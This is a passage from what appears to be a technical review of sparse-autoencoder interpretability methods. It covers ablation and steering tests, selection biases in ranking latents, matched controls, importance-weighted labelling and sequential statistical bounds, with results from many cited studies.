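That study ranked latents by the damage from ablating them, so it doesn't show how often the same latents would top a ranking by activation difference. A difference in text length between the datasets could easily put them there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the enormous values occur mainly on the first token. Suppose a latent has an activation of 156 there, like one Ronge and colleagues found, and zero everywhere else. Its average activation is 3.1 over a text of 50 tokens but only 0.3 over a text of 500. If one dataset had shorter texts, this latent would rank highly no matter what the texts were about.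 Leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%.

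## Does strong activation mean a strong effect on the output?

A latent can perfectly separate coffee passages from other text and still have no influence on what the model writes about coffee. To test for an influence, a researcher has to intervene by changing the latent's activation and seeing what happens to the output. The two usual interventions are ablation, which removes the activation, and steering, which raises or lowers it.

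### How ablation and steering work

Suppose the model is reading "My favorite drink is", and the coffee latent has activation *f* and direction *d*. The researcher then:

1. runs the model up to the layer that the SAE reads and records the internal vector *v*
2. replaces *v* with *v* − *fd* for ablation, or with *v* + *sd* for steering at strength *s*
3. runs the remaining layers on the changed vector
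4. compares the output with that of a normal run, for example the probability that the next word is "coffee".

Both runs contain the part of *v* that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors can't cause the difference.

Unlike ablation, steering can change the output even where the latent is inactive. A small ablation effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the latent, because other parts of the model may serve the same function. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studies how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The logit (the raw score behind a probability) is about 3.7 higher for "Mary" than for "John". Ablating a latent that responds to the correct name reduced this difference by 0.67 on average. With fifteen name latents ablated together, the model was still correct 98% of the time. Each latent concerns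 one name, so most prompts probably lost only one or two relevant latents, which makes this result weaker evidence of backup mechanisms than it may appear.

### What observation leaves out

If two latents always have the same activation but the later layers use only the second, the output will rise and fall with both across ordinary text, but changing the first alone won't affect it. In the notation of causal inference, E[*y* | *a* = 5] is the average output on inputs where the activation is 5, so it also reflects everything else that is typical of those inputs. E[*y* | do(*a* = 5)] is the average output when someone sets the activation to 5 and changes nothing else.

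Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs alone generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Let *F*(*v*) be the output, and let *w* be a direction of length 1 at right angles to every difference between the observed vectors. For any number *t*, the function

*F*ₜ(*v*) = *F*(*v*) + *t* *w* · (*v* − *v*₁)

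where *v*₁ is one of the observed vectors, gives the same output as *F* on every observed input. Yet steering by *s* along *w* changes the output by an extra *st*, which could be any amount in either direction. The same observations therefore fit any effect at all.

Someone who has the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient ∇*F*, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each part of *v*. The predicted effect of an intervention is then

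average over prompts of (change to *v*) · ∇*F*(*v*)

Guo and colleagues compare this with the prediction of a linear probe, where the predicted effect is the slope from regressing the output on a latent's score across prompts. They show that the two predictions can differ for exactly three reasons. The output may respond nonlinearly to the latent, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. Other activations may vary with the latent in ordinary text but stay fixed during the intervention. In an ablation, the prompts where the latent is most active may also be unusually sensitive or insensitive to its removal.

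### Where the two rankings part ways

Guo and colleagues measured the size of this gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. For steering, they moved the vector a distance *s* each way along the latent's direction and computed

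effect per unit = [*F*(*v* + *sd*) − *F*(*v* − *sd*)] / 2*s*

with steps ranging from a quarter of a standard deviation of the latent's score to five times its highest activation. For ablation, they set the latent to zero at every token but the first.

| Test on held-out prompts | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign for small steering steps | 100% | 50% to 79% |
| Correct sign for single ablations | 91% to 97% | 17% to 35% |
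| Ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first | 16 of 28 cases | 1 of 28 cases |

The probe also overestimated the size of the effect. For latents with the largest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step.

The ablation row makes the probe look worse than it is. The probe read only the last token, and in three of the models about 30% of the latents never fired there. The probe predicted no effect for those latents, which the test counted as a wrong sign. But probes that averaged over all positions still overestimated the effects overall.

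FDFI, a more elaborate score that allows for correlations between latents, ranked the latent with the largest effect first in only 3 of the 28 cases. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked 23rd raised this probability to 0.403. Ablating the latent ranked first barely changed it, although doing so altered the internal vector four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterward with a rule that required a contrast, so it does not show how common such cases are.

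They also compared whole sets of latents. They used each method to choose up to ten latents per task on training prompts, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in every combination of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in class means in most combinations, and larger effects on average than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. The gradient was bound to do well, since it selects for the quantity being tested. A large effect is also not necessarily useful, because ablating a latent could produce one by disrupting the model generally.

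Ranking latents by raw activation can also favor ones that have little effect on the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) found about 103 active latents per example, many of them strongly active but with little or no gradient on the output. The most active latents overlapped by 90% across different questions about the same passage, so they seem to reflect the passage more than the question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks.

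Among ten of the name latents, Munigety found that those that responded more selectively to their name as the correct answer tended to have smaller ablation effects (*r* = −0.56). The latent for "Sid" was 322 times as active when Sid was the correct answer as when Sid was the wrong one, but ablating it lowered the preference by only 0.34 logits. The latent for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and ablating it lowered the preference by 1.16 logits. With ten latents, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a negative relation.

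### Latents that detect and latents that drive

One reason for the mismatch is that some latents mainly detect what is in the text, while others mainly influence what comes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tried to separate the two. For each latent, they used the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much the listed tokens rise in rank and probability when the latent is steered after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

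They scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering moderately with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

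The low input scores show that latents rarely promote the same tokens that activate them. For example, a latent that predicts "hair" would normally fire on the word before "hair", which is not on its list of promoted tokens. A latent can therefore have a low input score even if its inputs are easy to explain.

Dropping latents with low output scores made steering work better. On AxBench, a benchmark where a language model grades steered text, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper's main claim, a two- to threefold improvement, is based on comparing the filtered scores with the SAE scores that the benchmark's creators published, 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with the team's own unfiltered scores, the improvement was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31.

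### Can effects be easier to explain than inputs?

Paulo and colleagues developed a way to score explanations of a latent's effects, called intervention scoring. For each latent, they sampled 40 prompts on which it was active, with equal numbers from five bins of activation strength, and cut each prompt off at the first token where it fired. A language model saw ten of the prompts, along with the next tokens whose probabilities steering had raised most, and wrote an explanation such as "numbers". On the other 30, Gemma 2 9B wrote up to eight tokens with and without steering. The score is

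average of [log P(explanation given steered text) − log P(explanation given normal text)]

where a second language model estimates the probabilities. A good explanation should be more likely after the steered text.

With enough steering, any latent could score well, because the model would repeat the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the model's predictions had changed by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This makes the comparison fair, but latents with little natural influence are steered more strongly. A high score therefore means that a latent's effects are easy to describe, but they may still be small at ordinary activations.

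Latents from a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than random directions. The intervention score was also slightly negatively related to the fuzzing score, which measures how well an explanation predicts where the latent fires. Latents whose inputs were harder to explain thus tended to have effects that were slightly easier to explain. One latent made the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it. All of these latents came from layer 32 of 42, where Arad and colleagues would expect latents that mainly drive the output, so the relation may differ in earlier layers.

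*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared whole autoencoders instead of single latents. The study trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. It ranked the SAEs by how well explanations of their latents predicted the latents' activations, and again by how well the SAEs steered the models. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

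Wang and colleagues then selected the latents in each SAE that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from this selection (the correlation was −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07). From this, they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective latents. Their test doesn't show this, because it used each SAE's percentage gain over its original steering score instead of its score after selection. More interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, and the same improvement is a smaller percentage of a higher score.

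### Does a label describe a direction or a range?

Even a latent that affects the output may not do what its label suggests. The usual check is to steer the latent at one strength and see whether the text fits the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead tested a range of strengths, for single latents and for several at once. They used small instruction-following versions of Qwen3 (1.7B), Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B).

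One Qwen latent got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples contained statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered the model with this latent while asking it questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. For scale, the model's internal vectors had an average length of about 1,577.

| Strength added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
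|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The label fitted the latent's normal range but not what happened above it. Raising the latent made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the label described the whole direction. At +500, the model instead began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

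However, the text at +500 was worse than the automatic check suggested, because the check detects very short answers and repeated words or characters but missed repeated phrases. Only 12 of the 96 answers had varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. The new style may therefore be partly a result of the model breaking down.

The result was cleaner in Gemma. Lowering a similar latent by 200 cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The drop in disclaimers is expected from the latent's label, so only the change to "we" is surprising.

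Not every latent changed its effect in this way. Raising a Qwen latent labeled "humans creating art" made philosophical vocabulary steadily more common until the strongest setting, where it dipped slightly. Another, labeled "metaphysical questions", seemed to reverse its effect at the highest strength, but 89% of those answers were broken. A search of 50 Qwen latents flagged one more candidate, which the researchers rejected on inspection. The search could easily have missed real cases because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style. The study gives no estimate of how common such cases are. The labels came from the study's own prompts, and top examples from a larger corpus might have suggested broader labels.

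Steering several latents together revealed effects that steering them one at a time had missed. Lowering any one of three Qwen latents by 500 left recipes and car repair instructions intact. Lowering all three replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Steering along random directions that distorted the internal vector by the same amount did so in 6 of 2,400. On Llama, steering one latent hard enough to match the distortion did about as much damage as steering three, so the extra damage there may come just from the larger distortion.

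### How selection returns inside an intervention

Intervening breaks the link between a latent and its usual companions, but the researcher still chooses the prompts and the strength. For small effects, ablating a latent changes the output on each input by roughly minus its activation times the output's sensitivity to it. The average effect is therefore about

−[average activation × average sensitivity + Cov(activation, sensitivity)]

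Suppose the coffee latent averages 10 on its top examples and 2 across all active passages. Even if the model is equally sensitive everywhere, ablation will have five times the average effect on the top examples. If sensitivity varies with activation, the covariance could change the average effect further or reverse its sign. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance term was larger than the first term for 17% to 52% of the latents they selected, depending on the model and type of ablation.

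A latent's effect on the output can also shrink when the wording changes, even if the latent still fires. When Munigety rephrased the name sentences, the latents' activations fell by only 10% to 20%, but the average effect of ablating a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested latents on a mixture of top examples, random text, and text where they fired weakly or not at all. The study covered 300 latents in each of four models and used a single steering strength for its main tests. One measure was stability, the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between a latent's effect on each text and its average effect. Stability is 1 if steering always pushes the output along the same line. Another measure was how many other latents the steering disturbed, relative to the size of the steering's effect.

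Duan then used statistics available before any steering, such as how closely a latent's direction resembles those of other latents, to predict which latents would steer cleanly. On fresh text, the latents predicted to steer most cleanly had an average stability of 0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.61 in GPT-2, but only 0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B. So in the two larger models, the effect of steering depended heavily on the text, and an effect seen on a few top examples may not carry over to other inputs. Duan's main scores pool all three kinds of text, so they don't show how much top examples differ from the rest. Activation strength was also a poor predictor of these side effects. Statistics that left it out did better in all four models, raising the average rank correlation by 0.18 to 0.39.

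Researchers often steer at a latent's highest observed activation or a multiple of it, which creates another problem. That activation occurred on a particular input, alongside other activations that normally accompany it, so adding it to an unrelated input can produce a combination that never occurs in practice. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the gradient's prediction was fairly accurate for most latents when one maximum activation was added. At five times the maximum, it was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the latents chosen by FDFI. Arad and colleagues' output score uses a larger multiple, adding ten times the activation of the most active latent on the prompt. This is a reasonable way to find latents for steering, but it provides little evidence of what those latents do in normal operation.

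Picking the best steering strength after seeing the results brings back the winner's curse. Suppose a latent steers equally well at six strengths, and each measured score has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the six scores will be 0.13 too high on average. That is nearly as large as the average steering scores of 0.13 to 0.17 that Wang and colleagues report for SAEs without selection. Averaging over many latents does not remove the bias, because each latent's best score is biased upward.

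Wang and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best of six strengths on five instructions and scoring it on another five. But they also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could have inflated the gains they attribute to selection. Arad and colleagues don't describe using separate prompts to choose the strength in their first test, where filtering roughly doubled the number of target tokens in the steered text. The filter also favored success on that test, because the output score and the measure of success used the same lists of tokens.

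## Which designs and controls guard against selection effects?

Most of these distortions have known remedies, many borrowed from medicine and survey research. In the simplest, a researcher keeps the top examples, also labels some weaker and inactive inputs, and weights each group by its share of the full dataset.

### Weighting each group

Suppose a latent responds strongly to 200 of 100,000 passages, weakly to 4,800 and not at all to 95,000. A researcher draws 100 passages at random from each group and checks which ones mention coffee.

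| Group | Passages | Share of the 100 that mention coffee | Estimated coffee passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Weakly active | 4,800 | 30% | 1,440 |
| Inactive | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |

coverage = (180 + 1,440) / 5,000 = 32%

firing rate on the property = (180 + 1,440) / (180 + 1,440 + 950) = 63%

Using the top group alone gives a misleading coverage estimate of 90%. Pooling the labels without weights would also be misleading. Of the 200 active passages in the sample, 120 mention coffee, so coverage would appear to be 60%. Only one inactive passage in the sample mentions coffee, so the firing rate would appear to be 120/121, or 99%.

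The weighted coverage has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The firing rate is less certain because it depends on the one inactive passage about coffee, which represents 950 others. Finding one such passage in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the firing rate could be anywhere from 24% to 99%. If the researcher labeled 1,000 inactive passages and found ten about coffee, the range would narrow to between 48% and 78%. Both firing-rate ranges treat the counts for active passages as exact. Extra labels should therefore usually go to the inactive group.

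### Choosing which inputs to label

Labels go further if a cheap method can guess which inactive inputs have the property. For coffee, a text search would do. Importance sampling makes use of such guesses. The researcher draws promising inputs more often, then gives each one less weight to compensate:

E_*p*[*h*(*x*)] = E_*q*[*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

Here *p* is the probability of drawing an input under uniform sampling, *q* is its probability under the chosen scheme, and *h* is the quantity to average. An input that the scheme draws with 50 times its uniform probability counts for a fiftieth as much.

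Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and a property across 50,000 images. That correlation is the average of *āᵢc̄ᵢ*, where *āᵢ* is the standardized activation on image *i* and *c̄ᵢ* the standardized label. The estimate varies least when *q* is proportional to the size of this product. The labels aren't known in advance, so they used guesses *ĉᵢ* from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase:

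*q*(*xᵢ*) ∝ |*āᵢĉᵢ* + 0.001|

This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error, both in simulations and with paid raters. Sampling by squared activation, which requires no guesses about the property, also did better than uniform sampling, but by a smaller margin.

The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare properties. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a single rater would wrongly mark about 130 of the others. The team used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability. Two raters who both see a lizard raise a prior of 1% to only 31%, but they raise a prior of 50%, based on SigLIP's estimate, to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as priors cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

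Testing each explanation with 90 images and two raters cost $0.72, or $720 for the study's 1,000 explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two savings. In a trial on five neurons with clear-cut properties, the estimated correlations were still off by about 12% on average, and the error would probably be larger for harder properties.

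The study compared five ways of explaining neurons in two image classifiers. Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations method, which fits the whole range of activations, performed best. Two methods that use language models to write explanations did no better than simpler ones, and the team suspects that relying on top-activating examples made their explanations too specific. Linear Explanations had also learned from SigLIP's labels, and using SigLIP's predictions as priors widened its lead, but it still came first with a flat 1% prior.

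Importance sampling can go wrong when SigLIP's guesses are bad. An image that SigLIP rates as very unlikely to have the property has a tiny *q*, so if it does have the property, it gets an enormous weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids this in tests of interventions by drawing a fixed share of cases from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

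### Matched controls

Random inactive inputs make an easy test. "Text about food and drink" would separate the coffee latent's active passages from random ones almost perfectly, because few random passages are about food or drink. A matched control is a comparison case that resembles the selected one in chosen respects but differs in the factor under study. Each kind of match tests a different rival explanation:

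| Inactive inputs with the same … | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Token | The unit responds to one word in any context |
| Position | It responds to the start of a document |
| Length | Longer texts give it more chances to fire strongly |
| Topic | It responds to a general subject, such as food and drink |

Matching also limits what the comparison can show. If every control mentions coffee, the researcher can learn what distinguishes the coffee passages that activate the latent, but not whether the latent responds more to coffee than to other subjects. Because matched controls are chosen to be unusual, an error rate measured on them is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole corpus unless the researcher weights it.

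Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found ready-made controls for images in *Spuriosity Rankings* by sorting the images of a single class by activation. The highest-ranked otter images show water, while the lowest-ranked show otters on land. Every image shows an otter, so the animal itself can't explain the difference in activation. The team applied this method to ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, and had people judge 5,000 pairings of a class with a unit. In 630 pairings, the unit responded to something other than the object, such as the water. All 89 classifiers they tested were less accurate on images that lacked such cues.

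These controls are only roughly matched. An otter on land may also be smaller in the frame or partly hidden, which could lower both the activation and the accuracy.

### Near misses and minimal pairs

A closer comparison uses minimal pairs, in which two inputs differ in only one property. Ma and colleagues paired ordinary texts with copies in which they had inserted words such as "wait". Ranking the latents and running the insertions took about an hour on one high-end GPU for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The search for counterexamples took about two hours more.

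Minimal pairs are most informative when the researcher analyzes them as pairs. Suppose the insertion raises a latent's activation by 1 on every text, but activations differ between texts with a standard deviation of 5. Comparing the texts with and without the insertion as two separate groups gives an effect size of only 0.2, even though a paired comparison would show a rise every time. Ma and colleagues compared the groups, so their test may have missed some small but consistent responses.

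A near miss is an input that almost fits the explanation. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses two kinds to test latents for relations such as planning and backtracking. Some express the relation without its usual wording, and others use the wording without the relation. An autoencoder trained on stretches of text, rather than single tokens, detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the usual wording. Two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

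The paper's score is the average of how often a latent fires when the wording is removed and how often it does not fire when only the wording remains. A latent that never fires and one that always fires would both score 50%, so it is important to report both rates.

### What should researchers not match on?

Comparing active and inactive passages can create bias if they are matched on a consequence of the activation. For example, a researcher might match passages on how likely the model is to write "coffee" next, but that probability is partly a result of the activation if the latent influences the output.

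Suppose the latent fires on 10% of passages and, independently, 10% of passages come from menus. The model predicts "coffee" exactly when the latent fires or the passage comes from a menu. If the researcher keeps only passages with that prediction, every inactive one comes from a menu, but only 10% of the active ones do. The latent would seem to avoid menus because matching on the output introduced collider bias. Such matching can also hide a real effect, since it removes the difference in output that the latent causes.

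It is safer to match on things settled before the model computes the activation, such as the words, their position and the source of the text. Matching on the model's answer, its confidence or the activations of later units is riskier because these all come afterward.

### Comparing a unit with other units

Controls for the inputs can't show whether another unit would have done just as well. Random directions are a good baseline for claims about patterns, as the BERT study showed. For explanation scores, a better baseline is a random set of latents that fire about as often as the ones being scored, because top-and-random sampling favors latents that rarely fire.

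Steering experiments need a baseline because any large enough change to a model's activations disrupts the model. Ma and colleagues steered with three of their candidate latents at twice the highest activation, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Before attributing these drops to what the latents represent, one would need to know how much random vectors of the same length reduce accuracy.

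*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes this comparison for contrastive activation addition, which steers along the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of examples. It used three kinds of control:

- random vectors of the same length
- vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels
- vectors scaled to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

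Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors shifted behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on held-out data (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). All three controls averaged close to zero. The most demanding control matches vectors on how much they disrupt the model, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt it by very different amounts. Disruption is a consequence of steering, but the researchers matched on it by setting each vector's strength, not by selecting cases by their outcome. Selection could enter only through the 5.3% of attempts where they found no match.

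The number of random vectors limits how low the *p*-value can be. With 20 random vectors as controls, the *p*-value for a given setting can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real vector beats all of them. With five controls, the limit is 1/6.

A steering vector can also have a larger effect than every random vector and still not do what its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length across several answer formats. The average effect was about 4.9 standardized units in the original format and similar in two others, but about zero when the answers were reversed. The choice of random vector barely mattered. Testing only the original format would have shown a large, well-controlled effect without revealing that it could disappear.

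### Separate data and fixed rules

Researchers who choose one latent from many need separate data to measure how good it is. Holding out that data makes the choice slightly worse, because noise has more influence on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 latents with as much noise as true variation, the winner's true score averaged 2.3 standard errors when researchers used all the data to choose. If they use only half, the average falls by 18% to 1.9 on the same scale, but the other half gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score.

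If the method also needs a threshold or a steering strength, researchers should set it using a third portion of the data. *Beyond Token Scale* sets its detection cutoffs on a separate portion of ordinary text. Researchers should also decide in advance how many latents to keep, what counts as active and which result would refute the explanation. They should divide the data by document, because two passages from one article can share the same coincidental features. Knockoffs are an alternative to splitting when researchers choose many latents at once.

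Researchers should look at the top examples from each of several corpora separately to catch illusions like the one in BERT. A second training run is a similar check for latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that leaving latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking fixed the artifacts it identified. This worked as well as retraining the autoencoder without that direction and took less compute.

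Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for explanation scores. Researchers repeat the whole evaluation several times, changing one thing, by default the random draw of examples. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap between lists of top latents is at least twice what chance would produce. The explanations remained similar even when their scores changed substantially, so checking their similarity isn't enough.

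The requirement for overlap is lenient. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average, so lists that share one latent would pass. Van der Ben and colleagues call the requirement a minimum condition. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the explanations and at least one measure of stability.

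### Testing hypotheses after selection

Some recent methods test an explanation of a unit as part of producing it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) begin with neurons whose strongest activations are far above their median. They group each neuron's top 20 images by appearance and use an image-text model to propose concepts for each group. An image generator then creates new pictures of each concept. The score is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images.

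For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of the beards activated it 26% of the time and those of the coat 98%, which showed that the beard label was a plausible mistake. Across many neurons in ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival method.

Part of that lead comes from another selection. The method discards every hypothesis that scores below average, then recomputes the average. If scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this would raise the average from 50% to 75% without improving any explanation. The method averaged 73% without the verification step, and that is the fairer figure to compare with 58%. This comparison may still be uneven if the other methods had to explain every neuron. Testing the surviving hypotheses on new pictures would show how much of the gain is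 real.

The test measures firing rate but not coverage, so a concept that describes a small part of what the neuron responds to can score perfectly. It also requires new images for every hypothesis and a generator that can produce them well. The average fell to 75% for a classifier of satellite images, which the generator reproduced poorly.

### Showing the explainer more than the top examples

Another approach is to give the explaining model better evidence. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried this on latents from two image models. Besides top examples, they used images with low activations, and top images that they had altered by intervention. To make the altered images, they changed one latent's activation by a factor *γ*,

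*v*′ = *v* + (*γ* − 1)*f* *d*

and used a decoder to turn the changed vectors back into a picture. For one latent, the top images left it unclear whether it responded to pale tail feathers or to the position of the tail. Raising its activation turned the tail white.

To test each kind of evidence, they had GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two images activated a latent more. The images in each pair were more alike overall than 99% of random pairs but had very different activations. The table averages the results over four datasets and both models, with 5,000 pairs for each dataset and model combination. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

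| Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| Written explanation from top examples | 63.6% |
| Top examples | 66.8% |
| Top examples and interventions | 67.5% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 71.7% |
| All three kinds | 72.7% |

Low-activation images raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and took almost no extra work to obtain, because the sorted list already contains them. Interventions added about 1 point and required a decoder trained for the image model. The low-activation images may have helped partly because the test also contrasts a high activation with a low one. A sparse latent is zero on most images, so the low-activation images were probably ordinary inactive images rather than ones that suppress the latent.

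Interventions helped less with written explanations, which are what most researchers want. In a smaller test with 200 latents, explanations written from top- and low-activation images were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% when interventions were added. The altered images are also imperfect evidence, because when Gu and colleagues fed them back into the model, the latent had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

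### Can researchers check results as they go?

Researchers often check their results partway through and stop once the results look convincing. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. If there is no real effect and someone tests the data so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

Anytime-valid bounds solve this problem. They have at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once, so researchers can look as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. Asiaee applies them to interventions whose results lie between 0 and 1. The simplest version divides the permitted error *δ* among all possible sample sizes:

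*δₙ* = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²), margin of error = √[ln(2/*δₙ*) / 2*n*]

After 2,000 interventions, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

A betting argument gives much tighter bounds. For each possible value *m* of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on whether the next result *Yₜ* will be above or below *m*. After *n* results, the gambler has

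*Kₙ*(*m*) = (1 + *λ*₁(*Y*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + *λₙ*(*Yₙ* − *m*))

where each stake *λₜ* depends only on earlier results. If *m* is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The bounds therefore exclude every value of *m* for which the gambler has reached 20. When results vary little, wrong values drop out quickly.

Asiaee tested this on the GPT-2 task of completing a sentence with the right name. The test corrupts the prompt, then restores the normal activations of a chosen group of attention heads. The betting bounds needed 102 samples to establish that restoring one group of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the normal behavior on average, while the simple bounds needed 1,875. Researchers can also search for failures as they go, provided they weight the results. But this can take more samples when the aim is to confirm a success, as in one test on an image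 classifier, where it took 131 instead of 64.

The bounds don't correct for choosing the best of many candidates. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction. For a simple interval with a fixed sample size, correcting for 32,000 latents only roughly doubles the margin of error, so keeping the original margin takes about four times as many samples.

The bounds also can't make up for a poor choice of test. Asiaee also examined simplified versions of an image classifier by swapping internal values between images. One version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different conditions. The GPT-2 score also counts any restoration that makes the output worse as zero, which can inflate the average.

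### What each safeguard leaves untouched

| Safeguard | Distortion it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling all activation levels, with weights | Inflated coverage and explanation scores | Rare mistakes that the sample misses |
| Measuring associations in the full data | Collider bias from selecting on activation | Confounding |
| Matched controls, near misses and minimal pairs | Explanations that are too broad or rely on a cue | Differences nobody thought to test |
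| Random directions and randomized networks | Patterns that appear without any learned mechanism | Whether a particular explanation is right |
| Latents with similar firing rates | Score advantages that come from rarity | Flaws that affect all latents equally |
| Steering vectors of equal length or disruption | Effects of disturbing the model in general | Dependence on the prompt or answer format |
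| Separate data for choosing and testing | Winner's curse and double dipping | Confounds present in both parts |
| Comparing a retest with the expected fall | Mistaking regression to the mean for a real change | The reason for any extra fall |
| Several corpora | Explanations that fit only one kind of text | Mistakes shared by every corpus tested |
| Low-activation examples for the explainer | Explanations based only on strong activations | Suppression hidden by rounding negatives to zero |
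| Ablation and steering | Mistaking activation for influence | Selective choice of prompts and strengths |
| Anytime-valid bounds | Stopping when the results look good | A poor measure or unrepresentative inputs |
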